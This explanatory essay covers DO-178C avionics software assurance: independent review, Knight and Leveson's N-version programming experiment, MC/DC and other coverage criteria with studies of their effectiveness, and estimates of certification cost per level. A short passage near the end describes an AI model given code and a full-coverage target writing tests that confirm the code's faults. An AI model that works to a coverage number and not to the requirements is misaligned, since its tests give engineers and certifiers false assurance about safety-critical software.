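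At levels C and D, only quality assurance objectives require independence. Level B requires it for 13 verification objectives as well as five quality assurance objectives, and level A adds another 12 verification objectives.

| Item | Independent at levels A and B | Independent only at level A |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Comply with system requirements; accurate and consistent; accurate algorithms | None |
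| Low-level requirements | Comply with high-level requirements; accurate and consistent; accurate algorithms | None |
| Architecture | None | Compatible with high-level requirements; consistent; partitions work |
| Source code | Complies with low-level requirements | Complies with architecture; accurate and consistent |
| Settings files | Correct and complete; verification achieved | None |
| Object code | Complies with low-level requirements | Copes with abnormal inputs to low-level requirements |
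| Tests and coverage | Statement coverage; decision coverage; connections between parts | Correct procedures; correct results; coverage of high-level requirements; coverage of low-level requirements; MC/DC; code added by the compiler |

The table omits tests of the finished program against its high-level requirements. Even at level A, the programmer who wrote the horn's code may write the test that times the horn. LDRA's explanation is that people usually collaborate more on high-level requirements, so one person's misreading is presumably less likely to go unnoticed. At levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must write the tests based on low-level requirements. At level A, a second person must also confirm that all the test procedures are correct, including the ones the programmer wrote.

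A quality assurance engineer checks whether the team followed its plans, for example by holding the reviews it promised, while a verifier checks whether the horn's code matches its requirements. The quality assurance engineer's independence includes the authority to make sure that the team corrects what is wrong, which a colleague who reviews code doesn't need.

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes how a company that makes level A flight-control software divides the work. The company has five to ten software developers and four separate groups, each with three to five people, for testing and analysis, quality assurance, configuration management, and contact with the regulator. Together, these groups outnumber the developers. DO-178C does not require a structure like this, but separate groups make it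 easier to show who checked what.

The regulator's audits are separate again. DO-178C doesn't say how closely a regulator should be involved. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is four audits:

- after the team has reviewed its plans and standards;
- after it has written and reviewed at least half of the code;
- after it has written and reviewed at least half of the tests;
- at the end, when the verification results are ready and the team has dealt with earlier findings.

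An auditor checks the horn's file to see whether the team met its objectives. The auditor may discover that the programmer reviewed their own level B code, but the audit does not count as the missing independent review.

### Do separate people make separate mistakes?

A second person is most useful if they notice what the first one missed. The best-known evidence on whether people working separately make different mistakes comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Their experiment with 27 programs cast doubt on N-version programming, in which several versions of a program vote. It tested whether the versions fail independently, as the method's supporters had assumed. Some supporters had even suggested that each version could be tested less.

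#### The experiment

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All worked from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An aerospace company had supplied the problem, and an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in its specification. The students could not discuss the work with one another. They sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

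Each student had 15 sample inputs with correct answers. A finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs equaled about 20 years of use, because the radar would detect such unusual events only about once every ten minutes.

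Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. The worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

But they often failed together. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, and the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

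P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

so the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates in the experiment, this comes to about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many, and the difference is roughly 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority of three voting programs failed on about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

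#### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Some of the faults that appeared in only one program were slips. One programmer typed the wrong index when looking up a coordinate, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests.

The shared faults were more often misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

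Two programs could also fail together without having the same fault. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a follow-up that studied the experiment's faults more closely, reports that the same awkward inputs triggered some faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Different backgrounds gave little protection against shared faults. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. A program by an Irvine programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that caused failures on the same inputs as faults in a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

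#### The criticism and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quoted them at length and responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much variety. They argued that a proper method would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. They also said that their own experiments had given different results.

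The complaint about the programs' quality is weak. They failed 0.07% of the time on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although his tests may have been harder. The students had also tested their programs before submitting them, and passing the 200 tests was only a requirement for entry.

The two sides also disagreed about the variety of the programs. The critics pointed out that their latest UCLA specification was 64 pages long, while Knight and Leveson's was only six. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it left the programmers free to choose their own methods. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, and its writers admitted that this had limited the variety of the programs.

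The critics countered that they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six programs before acceptance. But the vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA team had tested this. Further tests at UCLA after acceptance found five more faults, including one identical pair. The sample is tiny, but it fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that shared faults are harder to remove by testing.

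The best answer to the critics is a later experiment in which NASA and four universities produced 20 programs. David Eckhardt of NASA led the analysis, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programmers used a method close to the one at UCLA. The group, which included Kelly, ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

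The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines are very different from an airliner's software. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that N-version programming never works.

### What this means for a second reviewer

Reviewing differs from writing a second program because a reviewer sees the author's work, which might draw attention to a mistake or make it look reasonable. The factor of ten in the experiment therefore can't be used to estimate precisely how often an author and a reviewer will make the same mistake. A second reviewer could still help, since voting reduced failures considerably.

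It does suggest that people should not multiply error rates as if each check were independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project contains 100 mistakes. Eighty are slips, and a reviewer catches 99% of those. Twenty are misunderstandings that most engineers in the field share, and a reviewer catches only half of those. One reviewer will miss about 11 of the 100. Almost all of those 11 are misunderstandings, and a second reviewer will miss half of them too, so about five mistakes remain. Multiplying the two 11% miss rates would give an estimate of about one. The estimate is too low even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some mistakes are harder to see than others.

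The same problem can affect tests. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests are likely to make the same mistakes that many programmers make. For example, a tester who also forgets about 180-degree angles will not write a test for them.

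DO-178C's rule should therefore work best against slips and individual misreadings, such as the horn's "fifty successive readings". It offers less protection against a mistake that most people in the field would make, and very little against a wrong requirement that both author and reviewer accept as correct. DO-178C requires only that the reviewer be a different person, but choosing someone with different knowledge might help more than choosing another engineer with the same training. A specialist in numerical methods would probably have noticed the problem with cosines.

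Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that AI language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have started experimenting with generating many from one specification. Versions from the same model could easily share misunderstandings, as the students' programs did, so it would be wise to measure how often they fail together before relying on a vote among them.

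## What does structural coverage measure, and does it find errors?

At levels A, B and C, the software team must measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure its tests exercise. The team first writes tests from the requirements and runs them. A tool then lists the parts of the program that no test exercised, and someone has to explain each one. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, list the possible explanations in DO-178B:

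- The tests are incomplete, so the team adds more.
- A requirement is missing or inadequate, so the team corrects it and then tests it.
- The code is dead, meaning that it has no purpose and can't run or affect anything, so the team removes it.
- The code is deactivated, meaning that it is there on purpose but should not run on this aircraft. The team has to show that it can't run by accident.

Suppose the programmer of the cabin horn adds a line that silences the horn after one minute, without telling anyone. No requirement mentions this, so no tester waits a minute, and every test passes. The team discovers the line when the coverage report shows that it never ran.

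In his study for the FAA, *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, Chilenski (2001) argues that coverage is mainly a check on requirements-based testing and that finding errors in the code is secondary. The most common problem he had noticed behind gaps in coverage was an undocumented design or coding decision, which should have become a requirement with its own tests.

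He also explains why testers who know the requirements well can still miss part of a program. Suppose a program takes three lengths and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or no triangle. One programmer checks first whether the triangle is possible, then works out its type. Another works out the type first, then uses a separate check for each type to see whether the triangle is possible. A tester who thinks of "is it possible?" as a single question may exercise only one of those three checks.

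When a coverage gap appears, Chilenski advises the team to improve how it derives tests from requirements. Inventing an input to reach the unexercised code would close the gap faster, but such a test "only demonstrates how the system does perform", not whether it does what it should.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Suppose the horn should sound only if A, B and C are all true:

- A: the cabin air has been past the threshold for five readings.
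- B: the aircraft is in flight.
- C: the pilots have not silenced the horn.

The horn starts silent, and the code is:

    if A and B and C then
        horn := on;
    end if;

A, B and C are conditions, which are true-or-false expressions that contain no "and", "or" or "not". The whole expression "A and B and C" is a decision.

Statement coverage, required at level C and above, takes only one test here. If conditions A, B and C are all true, the program evaluates the decision and switches on the horn, so every statement runs.

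Decision coverage, required for levels B and above, needs a second test with A, B and C all false, so that the decision is true in one test and false in the other.

These two tests are weak. If the programmer had typed "or" in both places instead of "and", both tests would still pass, because the horn would sound when all three conditions were true and stay silent when all three were false. On the aircraft, the horn would sound throughout every flight, because B alone would set it off.

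Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which level A adds, takes four tests, because each condition has to change the outcome by itself:

| Test | A | B | C | Horn | What it shows when compared with test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | On | |
| 2 | False | True | True | Silent | A affects the outcome |
| 3 | True | False | True | Silent | B affects the outcome |
| 4 | True | True | False | Silent | C affects the outcome |

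Any of tests 2 to 4 would expose the programmer's mistaken "or". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but the other four add nothing here, because each has at least two false conditions and leaves the horn silent.

The same reasoning works for any number of conditions joined by "and". One test makes all n of them true, and n more tests each make a different one false, for a total of n + 1. Conditions joined by "or" also need n + 1 tests, one with all of them false and n that each make a different one true. Ten conditions therefore need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. John Chilenski and Steven Miller developed MC/DC to give confidence comparable to testing every combination, but with far fewer tests.

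MC/DC also requires tests to use every point where the program can be entered or left. It applies wherever the code contains a true-or-false expression, so it covers an assignment such as "Z := A or B" as well as an "if" statement. A condition that appears twice in one decision counts as two conditions, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" has three inputs but four conditions.

### Why three tests can be enough for one program and too few for another

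Two programs that always give the same answers can need different tests. Hayhurst and Veerhusen show this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Suppose a light should come on when exactly one of two valves is open. Let A mean that the left valve is open and B that the right one is. In the many programming languages that have an exclusive-or operator, the programmer can write "A xor B". Three tests achieve MC/DC: both valves open, only the left open, and only the right open. When both are open, closing either one turns the light on, so the tests show that each condition affects the result on its own.

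A programmer whose language has no such operator might write "(A or B) and not (A and B)". This is what each half of the expression does:

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False | Off |
| True | False | True | True | On |
| False | True | True | True | On |
| False | False | False | True | Off |

"A or B" is true in the first three rows. If the programmer deleted it and left only "not (A and B)", those three tests would still pass, but the fourth would fail because the light would be on with both valves closed.

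The rule for "or" gives the same answer. It requires a test with both inputs false and two tests with a single input true. The test with both valves open can't test the "or", because "not (A and B)" is false and keeps the light off whatever the "or" produces. Engineers call this masking. The team therefore needs all four combinations, and Hayhurst and Veerhusen suggest that testing every combination may be wise for any exclusive or.

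### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

To show that a condition affects the outcome by itself, unique-cause MC/DC requires two tests in which only that condition changes. Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change too, as long as their changes can't affect the outcome.

Suppose one test of the decision "A or (B and C)" makes only B true, so the decision is false. Another test makes A and C true and B false, so the decision is true. All three conditions change between the tests, but "B and C" is false in both, so only A can have changed the outcome. Masking MC/DC accepts this pair of tests as evidence about A, but unique-cause MC/DC does not.

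Sometimes no pair of tests can satisfy the unique-cause rule. In "(X = 0 and A) or (X ≠ 0 and B)", for example, neither "X = 0" nor "X ≠ 0" can change without the other. But if B is false, the second half is false whatever X is. A tester can then keep A true, change X from 0 to 1, and attribute the decision's change from true to false to "X = 0".

Chilenski compared the two forms, along with a hybrid, on logical expressions from five pieces of level A equipment and on a large set of generated expressions. He found them almost equally likely to detect an error. He recommended masking MC/DC because it works for more expressions and leaves testers more choice. According to MathWorks, which sells modelling and testing software, masking MC/DC is also acceptable under the official discussion paper on coverage.

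### Coverage of the compiled program

Even full MC/DC of the source code can miss instructions that the compiler added, which is why level A requires a separate check of them. Measuring coverage on the compiled program alone would not be enough either. Compiled code often handles a decision as a series of branches, one for each condition, and skips any that can no longer matter. Engineers long assumed that taking every branch both ways was equivalent to MC/DC in such programs, but this is false. For "(A and B) or C", three tests are enough to take every branch both ways:

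- A and B are true, so the program never looks at C.
- A is true, but B and C are false.
- A is false and C is true, so the program never looks at B.

A program that ignored A and computed "B or C" would pass all three. It would give the wrong answer when B was true and A and C were false.

### Coding mistakes that MC/DC can miss

Hayhurst and Veerhusen also examined which coding mistakes, taken one at a time, could get past a set of tests that achieves MC/DC of the requirement.

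The tests will usually catch a wrong operator, such as "or" in place of "and", and probably a wrong variable too. Suppose the requirement is "A and B" but the programmer types "A and C". C can be true or false in each of the three tests, so there are eight possible sets of tests. In six of them, at least one test fails. In another, all the tests pass but don't achieve MC/DC of the faulty code, so the coverage report reveals the mistake. The mistake goes unnoticed only in the last set, where B and C have the same value in every test.

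Misplaced brackets are harder to catch. Suppose a horn should sound if the aircraft is in flight and either of two sensors detects thin air, which is "flight and (left or right)". The programmer types "(flight and left) or right", so the right sensor can set off the horn on the ground. These four tests achieve MC/DC of both the correct and the faulty expression:

| In flight | Left sensor | Right sensor | Correct result | Faulty program |
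|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | On | On |
| True | False | False | Silent | Silent |
| True | False | True | On | On |
| False | True | False | Silent | Silent |

The results are identical because no test uses the right sensor on the ground. A different set of four tests might have included that case. The team could therefore report 100% MC/DC and still deliver a faulty horn.

### A trial on satellite software

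Critics in the aviation industry complained that MC/DC was expensive and found few important errors, but companies rarely published their test results. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied MC/DC to the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite built at MIT. The program had about 6,000 lines of C, and a failure could have meant losing the satellite.

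Dupuy and Leveson began with functional tests, written from the specification and run on a simulator. These found several errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large. The researchers then measured coverage and designed more tests to fill the gaps, which together took about 40% of the total testing time.

Much of the unexercised code handled errors that had not occurred during the functional tests, such as a failed sensor, a clock jumping backwards or an implausible reading from the power supply. Some of these checks were not in the specification, so tests written from it would not have covered them. The team also found dead code. One function, for example, limited the current to the satellite's magnetic coils, but another part of the program had made it unnecessary.

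Most of the extra tests passed, but the work revealed several errors:

- The program would crash while handling a bad reading from a magnetometer.
- If one sun sensor failed permanently, the program would discard the data from all of them.
- The program checked whether the solar panels were open by comparing a variable with 1. An earlier change had given each of the four panels its own bit, so the value with all of them open was now 15. The program therefore used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The two sets of figures were similar enough that nobody had noticed during the functional tests.

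This is good evidence that measuring coverage can find important errors, but much weaker evidence that level A's MC/DC is better than level B's decision coverage. Only 11% of the decisions in the program had more than one condition, and for the rest the two criteria are the same. The one problem that only MC/DC would have caught was harmless. Decision coverage could also have caught the serious error with the solar panels, but Dupuy and Leveson attribute this to luck, because it could have missed a similar error in a decision with "and" in place of "or".

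Dupuy and Leveson's trial also had no comparison group to show what a team might have found by spending the same 40% of its time on more functional tests.

### How much MC/DC adds to simpler criteria

Mats Heimdahl and colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran more controlled experiments, mostly on avionics models from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins. They put known faults into a program, generated tests automatically, and counted how many faults the tests detected.

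In *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, Heimdahl and George used a model of a flight guidance system, which works out how an aircraft should pitch and roll to follow its intended path. They made 100 faulty copies, each with one fault of a kind the model's developers had made. They then used a model checker, a tool that searches all the states a program can reach, to generate tests for each coverage criterion. A single test often covers several parts of a program, so they could discard most of the tests without losing any coverage.

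| How they chose the tests | Full set | Faults found | Trimmed set (average) | Faults found (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 66 | | |
| Decision coverage | 435 | 67 | 44 | 61.6 |
| MC/DC | 537 | 70 | 32 | 63.2 |
| MC/DC, counting only decisions the program actually evaluates | 334 | 72 | 32 | 66.8 |

MC/DC found only a few more faults in every 100 than decision coverage did. A hundred random tests found almost as many as either. The trimmed sets had the same coverage as the full ones but found 7% to 10% fewer faults, so a coverage figure can't fully describe how good a set of tests is.

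Some of the 100 changes may not have affected the model's behaviour, in which case no test could have detected them. The results are therefore better for comparing the criteria than for estimating how many faults each would miss. They also come from a single model that contains only logic and no arithmetic.

### The same logic, written differently

The exclusive-or example suggests that a team could make MC/DC easier to achieve by rewriting its code. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how much difference this makes.

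Suppose the horn should sound only if both sensors detect thin air and the aircraft is in flight. The programmer mistakenly types "or" between the sensors, and splits the calculation into two steps:

    thin := left or right;
    horn := thin and flight;

Four tests achieve MC/DC of these two lines:

| Left sensor | Right sensor | In flight | Correct result | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
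| True | False | False | Silent | Silent |
| False | True | False | Silent | Silent |
| False | False | True | Silent | Silent |
| True | True | True | On | On |

All four pass. The sensors disagree in only two tests, both on the ground, where the horn is silent anyway. If the programmer had written "horn := (left or right) and flight" on one line, MC/DC would have required those two tests to take place in flight, and the horn would have sounded when it should not have.

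Rajan and colleagues produced two versions of each of six avionics systems. The versions behaved identically, but one used many short steps and the other combined them into longer expressions. The researchers generated tests that covered the simple version as fully as possible, then ran them on the complex one. On average, the tests fell 29.5% short of the coverage possible there. One system, where coverage fell to 13.6%, accounts for much of that average. For the other five, the average shortfall was about 18%. Coverage hardly changed for two toy programs, probably because their decisions were simple to begin with.

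Simple steps can also hide useless code. In one of the six systems, tests could achieve 91% MC/DC of the simple version, but no tests could achieve more than 42% of the complex one. Much of the missing coverage involved conditions that could never affect the result, and coverage analysis should bring such conditions to a reviewer's attention.

Lower coverage would matter little if the tests still found the same faults, so Gay, Rajan and colleagues repeated the work on four of Rockwell Collins's systems with thousands of artificial faults (*The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, 2016). The table gives the median share of faults that three groups of tests found in the simple version of each system, with the number of tests in brackets.

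| System | Tests that cover the simple version | The same number of tests, chosen from those for the complex version | All tests needed to cover the complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 1.5% (27) | 25.0% (27) | 75.5% (450) |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 85.0% (69) | 88.3% (69) | 90.5% (250) |
| Vertical flight guidance | 51.2% (68) | 74.4% (68) | 90.2% (334) |
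| Lateral flight guidance | 61.0% (28) | 72.2% (28) | 82.6% (63) |

All the tests in the left-hand column achieved the highest possible MC/DC for their program, but for one system they found almost none of the faults. The complex versions needed two to 17 times as many tests, which explains part of the improvement, but the middle column shows that the individual tests were also better.

These figures assume that testers check only the program's final outputs. If they also checked every intermediate value, such as "thin" in the horn example, the tests for the simple version would find between 72% and 95% of the faults. But someone would have to work out the correct value of every variable at every step, which the researchers consider too much work to be practical.

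Programmers have good reason to split a long expression into short steps, which are easier to read and review. They also have a financial incentive, because the split code needs fewer tests. Gay and colleagues recommend letting programmers write the code as they like but measuring coverage on a version with the steps combined, which a tool can produce automatically.

### Coverage as a check and coverage as a target

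In the experiments on rewriting, a model checker generated the tests to achieve coverage. Under DO-178C, people are meant to write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, compared these two uses of MC/DC on seven systems: the four Rockwell Collins systems in the table above, a NASA model of a spacecraft docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump.

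To use coverage as a target, they had a model checker generate tests for each thing that MC/DC requires, and discarded the redundant ones. To use it as a check, they started with 1,000 random tests and kept picking from them until the coverage stopped rising. They compared each set with purely random tests of the same total length. These are the median shares of artificial faults that the tests found, judging only by the program's outputs:

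| System | MC/DC as a target | Random tests of equal length | MC/DC as a check | Random tests of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Spacecraft docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
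| Pump manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Pump alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, tests generated to satisfy MC/DC were worse at finding faults than random tests. The model checker that generated them produced only what was needed to meet the criterion. Its tests were short, and most of their inputs stayed at zero or "false". A test might reach the faulty line but end before the fault could affect any output. The random tests were longer and varied every input.

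When used as a check, MC/DC gave a small improvement on three of the avionics systems and made no clear difference on the other. This fits Chilenski's view that coverage is mainly useful for noticing what the tests left out.

The docking and pump systems gave the opposite result because much of their code runs only after a particular sequence of events. Random tests rarely produced those sequences and achieved only about half to two-thirds of the required MC/DC. The model checker could generate tests that reached that code, but they still missed more than half of the faults. Neither method is a close substitute for the requirements-based tests that DO-178C requires, since an engineer writing those would presumably know the sequence of events needed to dock the spacecraft.

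The pump systems also had ten real faults from their development, and these were harder to find by aiming at coverage. The researchers counted failing tests because all the faults were in the same program. In the pump manager, a median of 1.8% of the tests aimed at MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of random tests. In the alarm system, about 94% of tests of both kinds failed, mostly because of one easily triggered fault.

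Many of the real faults were omissions. For example, nobody had decided what the pump should do if it received start and cancel requests at the same moment. Gay and colleagues point out that coverage can't account for code that does not exist. This is the main limit of all three criteria. Coverage can reveal code without a requirement, but if both a requirement and its code are missing, the report will still show 100%.

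The same study tested observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion that DO-178C does not require. Under it, each condition's effect must also reach an output that the tester checks. Tests that the model checker generated to meet this criterion found more of the artificial faults than random tests did on all seven systems, and more than 90% of them on each of the avionics systems. But observable MC/DC is harder to achieve, and it did not consistently help find the real faults.

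A team under pressure to reach 100% coverage can easily start treating the check as a target. An engineer can write a test to reach an unexercised line, then look for a requirement to attach the test to. The finished report would look much the same as one from a team that had started from the requirements, as intended.

AI models that write tests could make this more tempting. If an engineer gives a model the code and asks for full coverage, the model has the same target as the model checker. It might write longer and more realistic tests, so the percentages above may not apply to it. But a model that works out the expected answers from faulty code may write tests that confirm the fault. If the code for the cabin horn treats metres as feet, the test might too. The experiments above avoided this problem because the researchers had put artificial faults into correct programs, and used the original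 versions to determine the right answers. It would be safer to have the model write its tests from the requirements alone, and to measure coverage only afterwards.

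## What does each level cost?

A line of level A software costs one and a half to six times as much as a line of level D, depending on the estimate. Companies seldom publish what their software cost. Most of the available figures come from firms that sell avionics, tools or advice, and few include any project data.

### A high estimate and a low one

The high estimate is in a 2009 report on the cost of certifying flight-critical radios. Rockwell Collins wrote the report, and Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic management, put it on its website. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, reproduced its figures for how many lines of code a developer completes in a day:

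| Level | Lines per day | Midpoint | Days per 1,000 lines at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25–64 | 44.5 | 22 |
| C | 15–40 | 27.5 | 36 |
| B | 8–20 | 14 | 71 |
| A | 3–12 | 7.5 | 133 |

Level A takes about six times as much work per line as level D at the midpoints of their ranges. The ranges overlap, so a fast team at level A may complete more lines in a day than a slow team at level B.

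Rockwell Collins labelled these figures "industry experience". Andreas Stucki compares several cost estimates in *What is the Development Effort?*, a guide from Solcept, an engineering firm that builds safety-critical systems. He could not find the source of the report's industry averages. Nobody outside Rockwell Collins can tell how many projects the ranges are based on. The company presumably knew its own costs well, but a supplier has little reason to understate them.

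The same report also contains a model with smaller cost differences between levels. According to Stucki, level C is 54% more expensive than D in this model, and B is 43% more expensive than C, so B costs 2.2 times as much as D. Based on the lines-per-day figures, B costs 3.2 times as much.

The low estimate comes from Vance Hilderman, whose company AFuzion sells training and advice on DO-178C. His *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts the cost of level D only 15% above that of medium-quality consumer or financial software, and level C 35% above D. It calls the software cost difference between B and A "quite minor". Stucki quotes him as putting the increase from C to B at 10%.

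| Estimate | C compared with D | B compared with C | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins, lines per day | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Rockwell Collins, milder model | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | Not given |
| Hilderman | 1.35 times | 1.1 times | "Quite minor" |

Hilderman draws on consulting work for more than 250 projects, so he has probably seen more of the industry than most. But his business depends on newcomers believing that they can afford the standard, and he gives no figures for individual projects. His numbers are also inconsistent. He says that DO-178C raises initial software costs by 25% to 40%, yet his increases of 15% and then 35% make level C 55% more expensive than ordinary software. IBM's *DO-178C compliance*, a page from another company that sells tools for such projects, gives the same 25% to 40% range, but this is weak confirmation unless IBM's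 figure has a separate origin.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates roughly agree about the step from D to C, which adds 36 objectives. They disagree about B and A.

Hilderman argues that a team at level C has already done most of the work for level B. It has written detailed low-level requirements and tested the code against them, and in his experience those tests exercise 80% to 90% or more of the branches. To reach the decision coverage that level B requires, the team only has to test the few remaining branches. He adds that good companies review code independently anyway.

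The remaining branches could still be expensive to test, since ordinary tests did not reach them. In Dupuy and Leveson's satellite trial, the extra tests for coverage took about 40% of the testing time. Their earlier tests came from the specification, though, and a level C team would also have tested its low-level requirements. The trial agrees better with Hilderman on the step from B to A. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report that Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not significantly more expensive than lower levels of coverage. That result would be less likely in a program with more complicated decisions.

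The change from DO-178B to DO-178C may explain some of the gap. Rockwell Collins was writing about DO-178B. According to Hilderman, many teams passed level C under that edition with vague low-level requirements and correspondingly thin tests. DO-178C made that harder, so level C became more expensive and the added cost of level B shrank.

The two sides may also count the cost of redundancy differently. Hilderman says that designers meet the stricter limit for catastrophic failure conditions mainly by adding hardware, which he counts as a system cost. A company that includes the second computer and the monitor's software in its level A project will report a much larger cost increase for the same aircraft.

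#### What "ordinary software" means

Hilderman's 15% for level D applies to a team that already plans its work, writes requirements and reviews code. He places such a team at level 2 or 3 of CMMI, a five-level scale for how disciplined an organisation's development process is. Stucki cites another of Hilderman's estimates, in which reaching level D multiplies the cost by about 4.4 for a team that does little more than write code.

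A different baseline can't fully explain the difference between the estimates, because Rockwell Collins also assumed a team at CMMI level 2 or 3. Stucki calculates from the Rockwell Collins report that level D would cost 2.0 to 2.9 times as much as that team's usual work.

#### What counts as cost

Some estimates leave out much of the work. Ganssle, in *Toyota's Expensive Software*, assumes that the best avionics code costs twice as much as typical commercial firmware, which he prices at $20 to $40 per line. But he excludes certification, which he says takes a huge effort. He has also found that developers typically claim to write 100 to 300 lines a day, but they count only coding time. His price per line also covers requirements, design, testing, documentation and release.

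Estimates that seem to measure the same thing can also clash. *Only 10 lines of code per day* (Koopman, 2010) gives a normal range of about one to three lines an hour for embedded software (software built into a device), or 8 to 24 lines a day. Rockwell Collins's range for level D is 25 to 64 lines a day. These figures would make level D avionics software cheaper than ordinary embedded software, which is hard to believe. They are probably based on different work or different ways of counting lines. It is safer to compare levels within one estimate than across estimates.

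#### How experienced the team is

*The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) describes calculations by O. Benediktsson for IEC 61508, a general safety standard that grades systems from 1 to 4. Software for grade 3, where a failure could kill one person, takes about 1.7 times as much effort as ordinary software. But a company with a very disciplined process is efficient enough to build grade 3 software for no more than an undisciplined company spends on an ordinary product.

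Ganssle calls this stunning, but the comparison is between two different companies. The disciplined one could presumably build ordinary software more cheaply too, so it would still pay extra for safety. Benediktsson also derived the result from a cost model, COCOMO, rather than measuring it on projects. His calculations give good reason to expect large differences between teams, but they don't justify concluding that a higher grade costs nothing.

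### Prices per line

Koopman (2010) estimated in *Embedded software costs $15-$40 per line* that ordinary embedded software falls in that range. He raised the range to $25–50 in 2015, partly because outsourcing to Asia had become more expensive. For avionics, Stucki quotes a range of $25–100 per line from Coverity, which sells tools for finding errors in code. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* reports Real-Time Innovations' figure of about $100 per line "in some cases". Real-Time Innovations sells connectivity software with level A evidence already prepared, so it benefits if customers expect a high price for producing their own. Ganssle puts the Space Shuttle's software at $1,000 per line.

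At Stucki's conversion rate of $50 an hour, Rockwell Collins's figures come to $33–133 per line at level A and $6–16 at level D. The level A range is consistent with the vendors' prices, but the level D range is below Koopman's and Ganssle's estimates for ordinary embedded software, which is another reason to doubt it.

### The record of one level A project

A completed project is a better check on the level A figures. Between June 2013 and December 2017, a Brazilian company developed the software for a fly-by-wire flight control system. The work took 270,560 hours and produced about 170,000 lines of code, or about 1.6 hours per line. That is about five lines in an eight-hour day, which is within Rockwell Collins's range of 3 to 12 but below the midpoint. At $50 an hour, each line would cost about $80.

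These figures may overstate or understate the project's productivity. An American supplier wrote the software closest to the hardware, and the totals may include its lines but not its hours, or the reverse. A tool also generated some of the code, which raises the number of lines per day.

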